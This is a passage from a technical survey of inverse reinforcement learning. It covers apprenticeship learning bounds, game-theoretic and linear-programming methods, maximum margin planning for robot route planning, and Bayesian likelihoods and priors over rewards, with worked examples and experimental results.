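The learner has only an estimate of μ_E, and errors in the estimate carry over to the policy. Abbeel and Ng prove that the final policy is within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

They split ε equally between the loop and the estimate. The estimate is within ε/2 of μ_E in Euclidean distance if each of its k entries is within ε/(2√k) of the corresponding entry of μ_E. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, gives the number of trajectories needed for one entry. The factor k comes from squaring √k, and the k inside the logarithm comes from requiring all the entries to be accurate at once. As before, 1 − γ appears because the entries can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

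The formula gives about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features, a tolerated error of a tenth of the largest possible value, and a 5% chance of failure. It does not depend on the number of states.

### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a 128×128 grid (16,384 states). The agent could try to move in four directions, with a 30% chance of a random move instead. The grid was divided into 64 blocks of 16×16 squares, with one feature per block, and each block had a 10% chance of a positive reward. The discount factor was 0.99. Over 30 rounds, the max-margin and projection versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds.

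A few trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than one would expect from the bound. The learner needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it which blocks had non-zero rewards. They also tested a program that repeated the demonstrator's action in states it had seen and acted randomly elsewhere, which needed far more demonstrations. Two other programs learned a single rule for choosing actions in each block and never matched the demonstrator's performance, because the best action can vary within a block.

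The comparison favours IRL because the IRL learner planned with the exact transition probabilities, while the copying programs used only the demonstrations. The features also matched the structure of the true reward. Under these conditions, 64 weights are much easier to learn than an action for each of 16,384 states.

The second test used a simulated highway where the car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds of the algorithm per style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. For each style, the table gives the collision feature as a share of driving time and the weight the algorithm gave it.

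| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

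The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably, though not exactly. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%. The weights mostly make sense, even though the theory gives no guarantee about them. In the last row, the demonstrator was indifferent to collisions, and the algorithm gave collisions a weight near zero and the middle lane a weight of 0.81. Since no true reward existed in this test, Abbeel and Ng could not measure policy loss.

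### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. The designer can then negate the bad features so that all the true weights are non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale the weights to sum to 1.

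They then treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ and an opponent chooses the weights that are worst for the learner in comparison with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

It is never negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator. If it is positive, some mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature and so has a higher value whatever the true weights are.

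Assuming that rewards in the two states are non-negative doesn't help with the coin-tossing demonstrator. Discounted visits always total 2, so the learner can spend more time in one state only by spending less in the other, and v* is 0. If the designer knows that only state 2 can be rewarding, there is just one feature. The demonstrator scores 0.5 on it and a policy of always going to state 2 scores 1, so the designer's knowledge alone raises v* to 0.5.

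Standard methods for solving games are impractical here, because the learner has a possible move for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on the features and plans for the resulting reward. It then shrinks the weight of each feature, most of all where the new policy beats the demonstrator by most, so that the next round concentrates on features where the learner lags behind. After T rounds, the learner's mixture gives each of the T policies the same probability. To be worth at least the demonstrator's value plus v* − ε, it needs

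T ≥ 9·ln k/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

where ε′ is ε/3 if the planning and the features are exact, and smaller otherwise. The dependence on the number of features drops from k·ln k to ln k, which for 64 features is a fall from about 266 to about 4. Because the weights add up to 1, the difference in value is never more than the largest difference on any one feature. The algorithm can therefore control the features one by one and doesn't need a small Euclidean distance over all of them.

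The same reasoning removes the factor k from the number of trajectories, which becomes 2·ln(2k/δ)/(ε′(1 − γ))², or about 14,000 in the earlier calculation. Syed and Schapire believe that this count also applies to the projection method. Zahavy and colleagues point out that methods of this type can't improve on 1/ε² rounds. Away steps may therefore be better when ε is very small, and multiplicative weights may be better when there are many features.

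Syed and Schapire tested both approaches on another simulated highway, with features that treated speed as good, and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method's policy collided at the same rate, while the game method's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method's policy copied this behavior, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the game method's policy drove at medium speed without collisions.

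Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove the same way with no demonstrator, when μ_E was set to zero, so the bad driver's demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. This is an advantage if the designer is right about the signs of the feature weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm inferred that a driver who kept hitting cars wanted to hit them, whereas Syed and Schapire's assumes that such a driver is incompetent. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the algorithm goes back to matching the demonstrator.

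### Replacing the loop with one linear program

All of these algorithms solve an MDP in every round and return a mixture of policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a way around both. Their variables are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers must be non-negative and, for every state s, satisfy

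Σ_a x(s, a) = p0(s) + γ · Σ_s′ Σ_a x(s′, a) · T(s′, a, s)

where p0(s) is the probability of starting in s. In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any x that satisfies these conditions belongs to a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. It takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_a x(s, a), where the sum covers all the actions in s.

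The feature expectations are weighted sums of the x(s, a), so the game becomes a single linear program that maximises B subject to these conditions and to each of the learner's feature expectations exceeding the demonstrator's by at least B. The maximum value of B is v*.

The same formula turns any mixture into a stationary policy of equal value. In the coin-tossing mixture, the average discounted counts in state 1 are 1 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. The equivalent stationary policy therefore stays in state 1 with probability 2/3, leaves with probability 1/3, and never returns from state 2. Its feature expectations are (1.5, 0.5), the same as the mixture's.

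Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of an optimal demonstrator's value on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. They tried several planners in the game method, and the table shows its times with policy iteration, which was usually the fastest. Times are in seconds, averaged over ten trials.

| Grid | Features | Game method | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 64 | 10.27 | 1.55 |
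| 48×48 | 64 | 35.33 | 8.62 |
| 256×256 | 64 | 1,469.56 | 588.60 |
| 48×48 | 2,304 | 1,402.10 | 11.14 |

With 64 features, the linear program was between 2.5 and 7 times as fast at every grid size tested. Its largest speedup over policy iteration, about 126-fold, came with one feature for every square of the 48×48 grid. The game method's running time grew steeply with the number of features because it has to evaluate each new policy on all of them in every round.

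The linear program did worse than the game method when the demonstrator was not optimal. Syed and colleagues built three drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of true weights. The driver that optimized only for speed had an average value of 8.25, the linear program's policy 8.84 and the game method's 9.83. The ranking was the same for the other two drivers. No policy can beat such a driver on its best feature, so v* is zero, and every policy that at least matches the driver on all three features is an optimal solution to the linear program. The solver returns one of these policies, but the objective does not favor those that do better on the other two features.

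### Larger problems

The linear program needs a variable for every state and action, so it can't be used for very large problems. Later methods work with samples instead. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) bases a stochastic algorithm on the linear program and its dual. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) restricts the visit counts to weighted sums of given functions and adjusts the weights by sampling a few states and actions at each step. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) keeps the game but improves the learner's policy only once per round instead of solving the whole MDP.

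A quantum computer could in theory speed up each round of Abbeel and Ng's loop. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) compares a quantum version with a classical one, both using approximate planning. The quantum version's bound on the time per round replaces k and the number of actions with their square roots, but it grows much faster as the error ε shrinks. If the planning error is negligible, halving ε multiplies the classical bound by 256 and the quantum bound by about 34 million.

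## Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches a demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An off-road robot needs a reward that also produces sensible routes on terrain nobody has driven. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced a method for this purpose. On such robots, a perception system computes features of the terrain, such as slope or vegetation, and a planner finds the lowest-cost route. Engineers usually hand-tuned the rule that converts features into costs. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns the rule from example routes.

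Ratliff and colleagues treat the task as structured prediction, which means predicting many interdependent things at once, such as the steps of a route, each of which has to start where the last one ended. In MMP, the weights turn features into rewards, and a planner finds the best policy for those rewards, which serves as the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make the prediction resemble the demonstration on every training map. The method does not assume that the demonstrator was maximising a reward. It therefore does not provide Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-equal value under every possible reward, and instead measures differences in behaviour directly.

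### A margin that grows with the error

Each of the n training examples has its own map (an MDP without a reward), features and demonstration. Let μ_i be the demonstrator's feature expectations on map i, and μ_i(π) those of an alternative policy π. The user also supplies a loss L_i(π), which measures how far π departs from the demonstration. The loss must be nonnegative and a sum of terms for individual state-action pairs. For routes, a natural loss is the number of states that π visits and the demonstrator did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that assigns only a small loss to passing close to the demonstrator's route.

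MMP then minimises

½‖w‖² + (C/n) · Σ_i β_i · ζ_i^q

subject to, for every map i,

w·μ_i + ζ_i ≥ max_π [w·μ_i(π) + L_i(π)]

Without the slack variables ζ_i, the constraint would require the demonstration to outscore every rival by at least that rival's loss. A route that strays by one square has to score only slightly worse than the demonstration, while a route through a building has to score much worse. ζ_i is the amount by which map i falls short of this requirement, and C sets how heavily the objective penalizes that shortfall. The exponent q is 1 or 2, and β_i can correct for differences in the length of the demonstrations.

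In the two-state example, let each state be its own feature, and let the loss be the discounted number of actions that disagree with the demonstrator's. A disagreeing action t steps after the start adds 0.5^t to the loss. It also puts the agent in state 1 instead of state 2 one step later, which lowers the rival's score by 0.5^(t+1)·(w2 − w1). The demonstration therefore wins by the required margin if

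0.5^(t+1) · (w2 − w1) ≥ 0.5^t

which simplifies to w2 − w1 ≥ 2 for every t. Rivals that disagree several times lead to the same inequality, because both sides add up. The shortest weight vector that satisfies it is w = (−1, 1), the same answer that Ng and Russell's program gave. There, the limits on the reward set its scale. Here, the loss does, so the rewards need no limits.

A fixed margin would not work in this example if it applied to every possible rival. A rival that differs from the demonstrator only on its eleventh move scores (w2 − w1)/2,048 less. A margin of 1 would therefore require w2 − w1 to be at least 2,048, and a rival that differed only on a later move would require even more.

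The scaled margin also lets the user handle redundant actions, which cause problems for Ng and Russell's program. In the earlier example, the extra action leads to state 2 with probability 0.99. Assigning this action a loss of 1 makes the constraint w2 − w1 ≥ 200, while a loss of 0.01 returns it to w2 − w1 ≥ 2. But the user has to know that the action is nearly equivalent to the demonstrator's, and the learned reward depends on this judgement.

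### From one constraint per policy to one per action

Each constraint contains a maximum over all policies on the map, and even small maps have too many policies to list. Ratliff and colleagues use linear-programming duality to avoid listing them.

The score of a policy plus its loss is a weighted sum of the discounted visit counts x(s, a) that Syed, Bowling and Schapire later used, so finding the best rival is a linear program. Every such program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimise Σ_s p0(s)·v(s), where p0(s) is the probability of starting in s, subject to

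v(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′) for every state s and action a

where φ(s, a) lists the features of the pair and l(s, a) is the charge for it. The smallest v that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function for a reward of w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a).

The original constraint requires w·μ_i + ζ_i to be at least as large as the maximum, and so at least as large as the smallest possible Σ_s p0(s)·v(s). That is true exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities above together with

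w·μ_i + ζ_i ≥ Σ_s p0(s) · v(s)

The solver can therefore solve for v together with w and ζ. For an MDP with ten states and four actions, 41 inequalities per map replace more than a million. In the two-state example with a start in state 1, w = (−1, 1) and v = (0, 2) make both sides of the last inequality zero, so no slack is needed.

The result is a quadratic program whose number of constraints grows linearly with the number of state-action pairs and examples. Solving it is still at least as hard as solving an MDP by linear programming, which is often much slower than using a specialised planner such as A*, a shortest-path search algorithm.

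### Learning by planning

To make use of fast planners, Ratliff and colleagues remove the constraints. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as it has to be, so it equals the gap between the two sides of its constraint. Substituting this gap into the objective gives

c(w) = (1/n) · Σ_i β_i · (max_π [w·μ_i(π) + L_i(π)] − w·μ_i)^q + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

with λ in the role of 1/C. With q = 1, this is the hinge loss of support vector machines, extended to policies. (Later Bayesian work reads the same two terms as a likelihood and a prior.)

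The gap for map i is at least L_i(π̂), the loss of the policy π̂ that the robot would follow. This is because the gap is at least w·μ_i(π̂) + L_i(π̂) − w·μ_i, and w·μ_i(π̂) is at least w·μ_i since π̂ is optimal for w. Reducing the gaps therefore forces the planner's behaviour towards the demonstrations, whatever the demonstrator's motives were.

The function c is convex, but it has kinks where the best rival changes. Ordinary gradients don't exist at a kink, so the method uses subgradients, the slopes of straight lines or planes that touch the function at one point and lie nowhere above it. For a fixed rival π, the gap is linear in w with slope μ_i(π) − μ_i. The slope for the best rival π_i* is a subgradient of the maximum. With q = 1, the whole subgradient is

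g = (1/n) · Σ_i β_i · (μ_i(π_i*) − μ_i) + λw

and with q = 2, each map's term is also multiplied by twice its gap. The algorithm starts from w = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. On each map, plan an optimal policy for the loss-augmented reward w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a).
2. Compute that policy's feature expectations and subtract the demonstrator's.
3. Replace w by w − ηg, where η is the step size.

Learning lowers the weights of features that occur more often in the planner's route than in the demonstrated route, and raises the weights of those that occur less often. The loss-augmented reward adds a bonus for every departure from the demonstration, so the planner reproduces the demonstrated route only when the learned rewards outweigh the bonus. Without the bonus, learning could stop as soon as the demonstrated route had a higher reward than the alternatives by any amount.

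The two-state example illustrates this with λ = η = 0.5. In the first round, the reward consists only of bonuses, so the planner always goes to state 1. Its feature expectations are (2, 0) and the demonstrator's are (1, 1), so w moves to (−0.5, 0.5). The next two rounds give (−0.875, 0.875) and (−1.156, 1.156). The bonus is then too small to make the planner deviate from the demonstration, so only the penalty acts on w, which shrinks to (−0.867, 0.867). From then on, w2 alternates between about 0.86 and 1.14, on either side of its value at the minimum, (−1, 1).

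Users can also build in what they know by having the penalty pull w towards a prior guess instead of zero, or by adding constraints, such as requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. A* needs positive costs. If the features are non-negative, the algorithm can ensure this by setting to zero any weight that would make a feature rewarding.

### What the theorems guarantee

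The alternation in the example is typical of a constant step size. Ratliff and colleagues prove that, if η is at most 1/λ and no subgradient near the minimum w* is longer than G, then after t rounds

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖² + ηG²/λ

The first term shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is called a linear rate. The second term stays constant across rounds, so the theorem guarantees only that w gets within G·√(η/λ) of the minimum. Halving the step size halves the second term but roughly doubles the number of rounds. If the step size instead falls in proportion to 1/t, w converges to the minimum, but at a slower, sublinear rate. Under either rule, the objective may rise in some rounds because the step sizes are fixed in advance.

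The second theorem concerns online learning, where the robot sees one map at a time, plans a route, is shown the correct route and then updates w. It assumes that the features in each state have length at most 1. It also assumes that some w* would have met the full margin on every map with no slack. With a step size of 1/(iλ) on map i, the total loss over n maps is then at most

(1/λ) · (1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖²

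Choosing λ to make the two terms equal gives 2‖w*‖·√(n(1 + ln n)), which the paper prints without the 2. The average loss per map therefore tends to zero, and is at most about 0.47·‖w*‖ after 100 maps and 0.06·‖w*‖ after 10,000. However, the user has to know n and ‖w*‖ beforehand to choose λ this way.

Ratliff and colleagues emphasise that this bound doesn't depend on the size of the policy, and that with a fixed margin it would be much weaker and grow with the size of the map. The stated assumption about features seems too weak to support the first claim. A subgradient adds up features along a whole route, so it can be large on long routes even if the features in each state are small. The constant in the bound can stay fixed only if these totals are limited too.

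### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Few human demonstrators are optimal for any reward that the features can express, and the slack allows for this. Suppose that the learner in the two-state example has ten demonstrations from state 1. In eight the demonstrator always goes to state 2, and in two it always goes to state 1. Writing d for w2 − w1, the gap is max(0, 2 − d) for each of the eight and max(0, 2 + d) for each of the two. Between d = −2 and d = 2, the average gap is

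0.8·(2 − d) + 0.2·(2 + d) = 2 − 0.6d

which falls until d reaches 2 and rises afterwards. If λ is at most 0.6, the solution is again (−1, 1), the same as if the two odd demonstrations did not exist. Their slack is 4 each and that of the others is zero.

The resulting policy always goes to state 2. Abbeel and Ng's method would match the average feature expectations, (1.2, 0.8), with a mixture that goes to state 1 in a fifth of its runs. MMP corrects the two odd demonstrations if they were mistakes, but discards information about the demonstrator if they were not. Squaring the slack gives outliers more influence. For very small λ, the solution is then (−0.6, 0.6), which still favours state 2 but by less.

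Even with slack, the method selects a zero reward when the demonstrations contradict one another evenly. With five demonstrations of each kind, the average gap is 2 for every d between −2 and 2, and the penalty on w selects (0, 0). The demonstrator that stays in whichever state it starts in also leads to a zero reward, as it did in Ng and Russell's program. Without slack, its two demonstrations would require both w1 − w2 ≥ 2 and w2 − w1 ≥ 2, which is impossible. A large slack indicates a poor fit, but the cause could be the demonstrator, the features or the map.

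The guarantee also weakens without a perfect w*. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, drops that assumption, and the bound on total loss gains an extra term, the sum of the gaps that remain under w*. If no single reward explains the data, the average of these gaps may not tend to zero, so the bound on the average loss may not either. For new examples from the same source as the training data, the paper shows that, with high probability, the expected loss of the averaged weights is at most the average gap during training plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples.

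It also reports a test of the scaled margin on handwriting rather than planning. With 600 training and 5,500 test examples in each round, the scaled margin generalised noticeably better than a fixed margin, and a method with no margin overfitted quickly.

### Route-planning experiments

Ratliff and colleagues' original experiments used square-grid maps with moves to any of the eight neighbouring cells, A* as the planner and squared slack. In the first experiment, the features came from one overhead satellite image, with its colours sorted into five classes and smoothed copies added. Using the same algorithm and features, training on a single example route that followed a road produced a policy that followed roads in a different region, while training on a route that kept to the trees produced a policy that stayed among trees.

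The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter, including the elevation, reflectance and local shape of the ground. In regions left out of training, the planned routes often matched the teacher's. Where they didn't, they still kept to the roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two other methods did worse than MMP on these data. One was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It chose the right move 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor. Even at 85%, if errors were independent, it would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4% of the time. The other was a regression that learned costs from regions a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The regression's cost maps looked right, but its routes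 had a clearly higher loss than MMP's on the held-out regions.

These results support the claim that training should involve the planner. They provide less evidence about how well MMP generalises, since most are pictures of typical routes from a few regions.

### Costs that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of features can be too crude for real terrain. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues tested MMP with only a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. No weighted sum of these separates roads from their surroundings, so MMP learned a nearly uniform cost and the planner produced straight paths.

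Their extension, MMPBoost, builds new features during training. It first fits the weights for the current features and plans the best route under the loss-augmented costs. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the cells on that route from those on the teacher's route, applies the classifier to every cell of every map, and adds its output as a feature. The new feature raises the cost of terrain like that on the planned route and lowers the cost of terrain like that on the teacher's. With the same greyscale image, the first feature that MMPBoost built mostly detected roads. MMPBoost also outperformed ordinary MMP with hand-designed features for the image.

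A second test used 301 examples from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving by an experienced operator. MMPBoost chose local routes within ten metres of the robot. Within a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than the existing cost system's, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. But MMPBoost started from the engineers' feature maps, and the loss measured similarity to the operator's driving, which was not what the engineers had tuned their system for.

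*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes the limitation that MMPBoost's classifiers learn only from the teacher's route and the current best route. The paper's own method considers the whole state space when it builds features.

*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) presented a family of nonlinear methods called LEARCH. The exponentiated version updates the logarithm of the cost function. In each round, the algorithm plans a route, labels the features along it +1 and those along the teacher's route −1, and fits a regression to the labels. It then adds a multiple of this regression to the log-cost. Because the cost is an exponential, repeated reductions bring it closer to zero but never make it negative, so A* can always use it. Any standard regression method works, so the cost can be a nonlinear function of the features.

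Ratliff and colleagues applied LEARCH to walking, grasping and off-road navigation, including hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving. They believed these included the first practical applications of inverse optimal control to robots. They also criticised methods that match feature expectations. They argued that on real problems almost no optimal policy matches a demonstrator's feature counts, while infinitely many mixtures of policies do, and these mixtures can behave very differently. LEARCH instead returns one deterministic policy.

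### Margins on road networks

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reported a much larger comparison, in which drivers' preferences were learned from the routes they took. Its method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), assumes that a driver chooses probabilistically for the first H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. With H = 0, RHIP reduces to MMP if the loss bonus counts as part of the reward. With H = 1 it becomes a form of Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited H it becomes maximum entropy IRL, which makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

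MMP takes the least computation to train of these methods because it needs only a shortest-path search. The table shows how often each method predicted the driver's exact route, as a percentage of car journeys in each of nine test areas. The margin column gives results for the LEARCH variant of MMP. The Bayesian method returns only the most probable reward.

| Reward model | Margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
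|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| One adjustment per road segment | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Network plus adjustments | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The margin method came last in every row. With a weighted sum of features, it did slightly worse than the hand-tuned costs that training started from, which scored 42.7%, but it beat them on two-wheeler journeys. The paper attributes the weakness to noise in real data. Drivers often choose different routes between the same two points, and MMP requires each of these routes to beat all the others by a margin, whereas a probabilistic model can give several routes a substantial probability.

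But the reward model mattered more than the choice of objective. When the reward included one adjustment per road segment, the margin method outperformed every method that used only a weighted sum, and it was within a percentage point of the best method in its row.

### Margins for the rewards of language models

Researchers have also used the margin objective to infer the reward a language model was trained on. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, trained small language models to produce less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of outputs per model family, with one output in each pair from the original model and one from the retrained model. The loss for a pair is max(0, M − Δ), where M was 0.8 and Δ is the learned reward of the retrained model's output minus that of the original's.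 The method treats each output as a single action, so it needs no planner.

They add a larger required margin for "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. They prove that this shrinks the set of feasible rewards and conclude that the reward becomes less ambiguous. This conclusion is doubtful because, in the linear model that the proof covers, a reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet any set of margins if scaled up enough. The larger margins therefore exclude such a reward only when its scale is too small, and scale does not affect how it ranks outputs.

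The experimental results are also mixed. Patel and colleagues measure the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences in offset and scale. For Pythia-410M, one of the models tested, the distance was 0.686 with ordinary margin-based IRL. Using toxicity labels to identify failures reduced it to 0.669. Identifying failures from the method's own small margins raised it to 0.850, although the reward classified outputs slightly better. Patel and colleagues describe this self-supervised approach as the most faithful, but by this measure it was the least faithful of the three.

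The learned rewards were still useful for training. Retraining a base model with a failure-aware reward reduced the share of toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% with a standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward.

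## The Bayesian model of the demonstrator and the prior over rewards

Maximum margin methods return a single reward, whereas Ramachandran and Amir treat each observed action as evidence about every possible reward. An action that is good under one reward and bad under another makes the first reward more probable but doesn't rule out the second. To calculate how probable each reward is, they use a prior over rewards and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions under each reward.

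### From assumptions to a likelihood

The data D are a list of pairs (s_i, a_i), each recording that the demonstrator took action a_i in state s_i. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise its total reward, so it doesn't, for example, sometimes act at random to explore. They also assume that its policy is stationary, so its choice of action depends only on the current state. The demonstrator need not be optimal, since it could have learned its policy by reinforcement learning and still be making mistakes.

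Ramachandran and Amir conclude from stationarity that the actions are independent given the reward, so the probability of the list is a product with one factor per state-action pair. (The probability also depends on where each action led, but those transition probabilities are the same under every reward and cancel.) Independence doesn't strictly follow from stationarity, because a demonstrator that has learned the wrong action in some state will repeat it on every visit, and each repetition enters the product as if it were new evidence.

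For a single pair, they use an exponential of the Q*-value:

P(s_i, a_i | R) = (1/Z_i) · exp(β · Q*(s_i, a_i))

Z_i is a normalising constant, and β is the inverse temperature, which they write as α. They chose this form because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to reason with. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the framework works with any model of the demonstrator, and only the likelihood changes. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the exponential form by citing studies in which it predicted human actions well.

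Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over all rewards in the prior. It is the same for every R, so it affects only the scale of the posterior.

### The meaning of β

Under a given reward, the demonstrator's odds of choosing one action over another in the same state are exp(β × the difference in their Q*-values). In the two-state example with rewards (0, 1), going to state 2 has a Q*-value 0.5 higher than the other action. If β is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. If β is 2, the odds are e to 1, so it goes to state 2 about 73% of the time. This probability rises to 99.3% when β is 10 and approaches 100% as β tends to infinity.

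The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β = 2 describes an erratic demonstrator if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a very reliable one if they are in the hundreds. The model also makes mistakes more common when they lose less reward. With rewards (0.9, 1) and β = 2, the demonstrator goes to state 2 only 52% of the time.

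Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a known parameter, but users usually have to guess it. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, explain that if β is too low, rewards that fit the data worse than the true one can look more plausible. If β is too high, they note, similar rewards have very different likelihoods, which makes a good one hard to find and causes the likelihood to outweigh the prior.

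### The normalising constant

The probabilities of the actions available in a state must add up to 1, so Z_i should be the sum of exp(β · Q*(s_i, a)) over all actions a. This sum depends on the reward because Q* does. Ramachandran and Amir never write it out. They combine the Z_i into a single constant, which they drop in a proof about their sampling algorithm, leaving exp(β · Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i)) times the prior. Dropping the constant is correct only if it is the same for every reward.

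The two-state example shows how much this matters. (The calculation is not from Ramachandran and Amir or any of the later papers.) Suppose the learner sees the demonstrator go to state 2 once from each state. When r2 ≥ r1, the Q*-values of these moves are r1 + r2 and 2·r2, so the unnormalised exponent is

β(r1 + 3·r2)

When r1 is larger than r2, the exponent is β(2·r1 + 2·r2). In both cases, the exponent is largest at (1, 1) within the limits on the rewards. The unnormalised likelihood is therefore highest for a constant reward, under which the demonstrator is indifferent to where it goes.

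With normalisation over the two actions, the probability of going to state 2 is the same in both states:

P(go to 2) = σ(β(r2 − r1)/2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With β = 2, this is σ(r2 − r1) per observation. The table compares the two versions for this β, with unnormalised values shown relative to the value at (1, 1).

| r1 | r2 | Unnormalised, both moves | Normalised, both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
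| −1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.776 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.534 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0003 | 0.014 |

Without normalisation, the rewards (1, 0.5) score higher than (−1, 1), even though both observed moves would be mistakes under (1, 0.5). Adding 0.5 to both rewards also multiplies the unnormalised likelihood by e⁴, or about 55, whereas adding a constant to both does not change the normalised likelihood.

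The normalised version is now standard. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Brown and Niekum both use it and credit it to Ramachandran and Amir, which obscures how it differs from the 2007 formula. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used that formula in its unnormalised form and called it an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach.

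The same problem arises in models that assign probabilities to whole trajectories. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, prove that a learner can ignore the normaliser if it doesn't vary with the reward, but they consider this hard to arrange in practice. In their example, a robot has to work out whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and all the rewards are lower if the person wants it horizontal. When the person demonstrates a perfectly horizontal cup, their formulas with β = 1 and equal prior probabilities give "horizontal" a probability of 95% with the normaliser and 3% without it. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) gives a similar example with two tasks, in which the learner assigns every trajectory to the task with the larger rewards unless it normalises.

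### Priors that treat each state separately

As β tends to infinity, the normalised likelihood in the two-state example approaches 1 wherever r2 > r1 and 0 wherever r2 < r1. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the feasible reward set, so the prior alone determines the relative probability of (−1, 1) and (0.9, 1). With a less reliable demonstrator, the likelihoods of these two rewards differ, but the prior still determines the relative probabilities of rewards that differ only by a constant.

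Ramachandran and Amir mostly suggest priors under which the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what the learner knows.

| Prior | Density of a reward r, up to a constant | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 between −R_max and R_max | No prior knowledge |
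| Gaussian | exp(−r²/(2τ²)) | Most rewards are negligible |
| Laplacian | exp(−\|r\|/b) | Most rewards are negligible |
| Beta | 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max | A few goal states have high rewards |

Here τ and b set how far rewards typically lie from zero.

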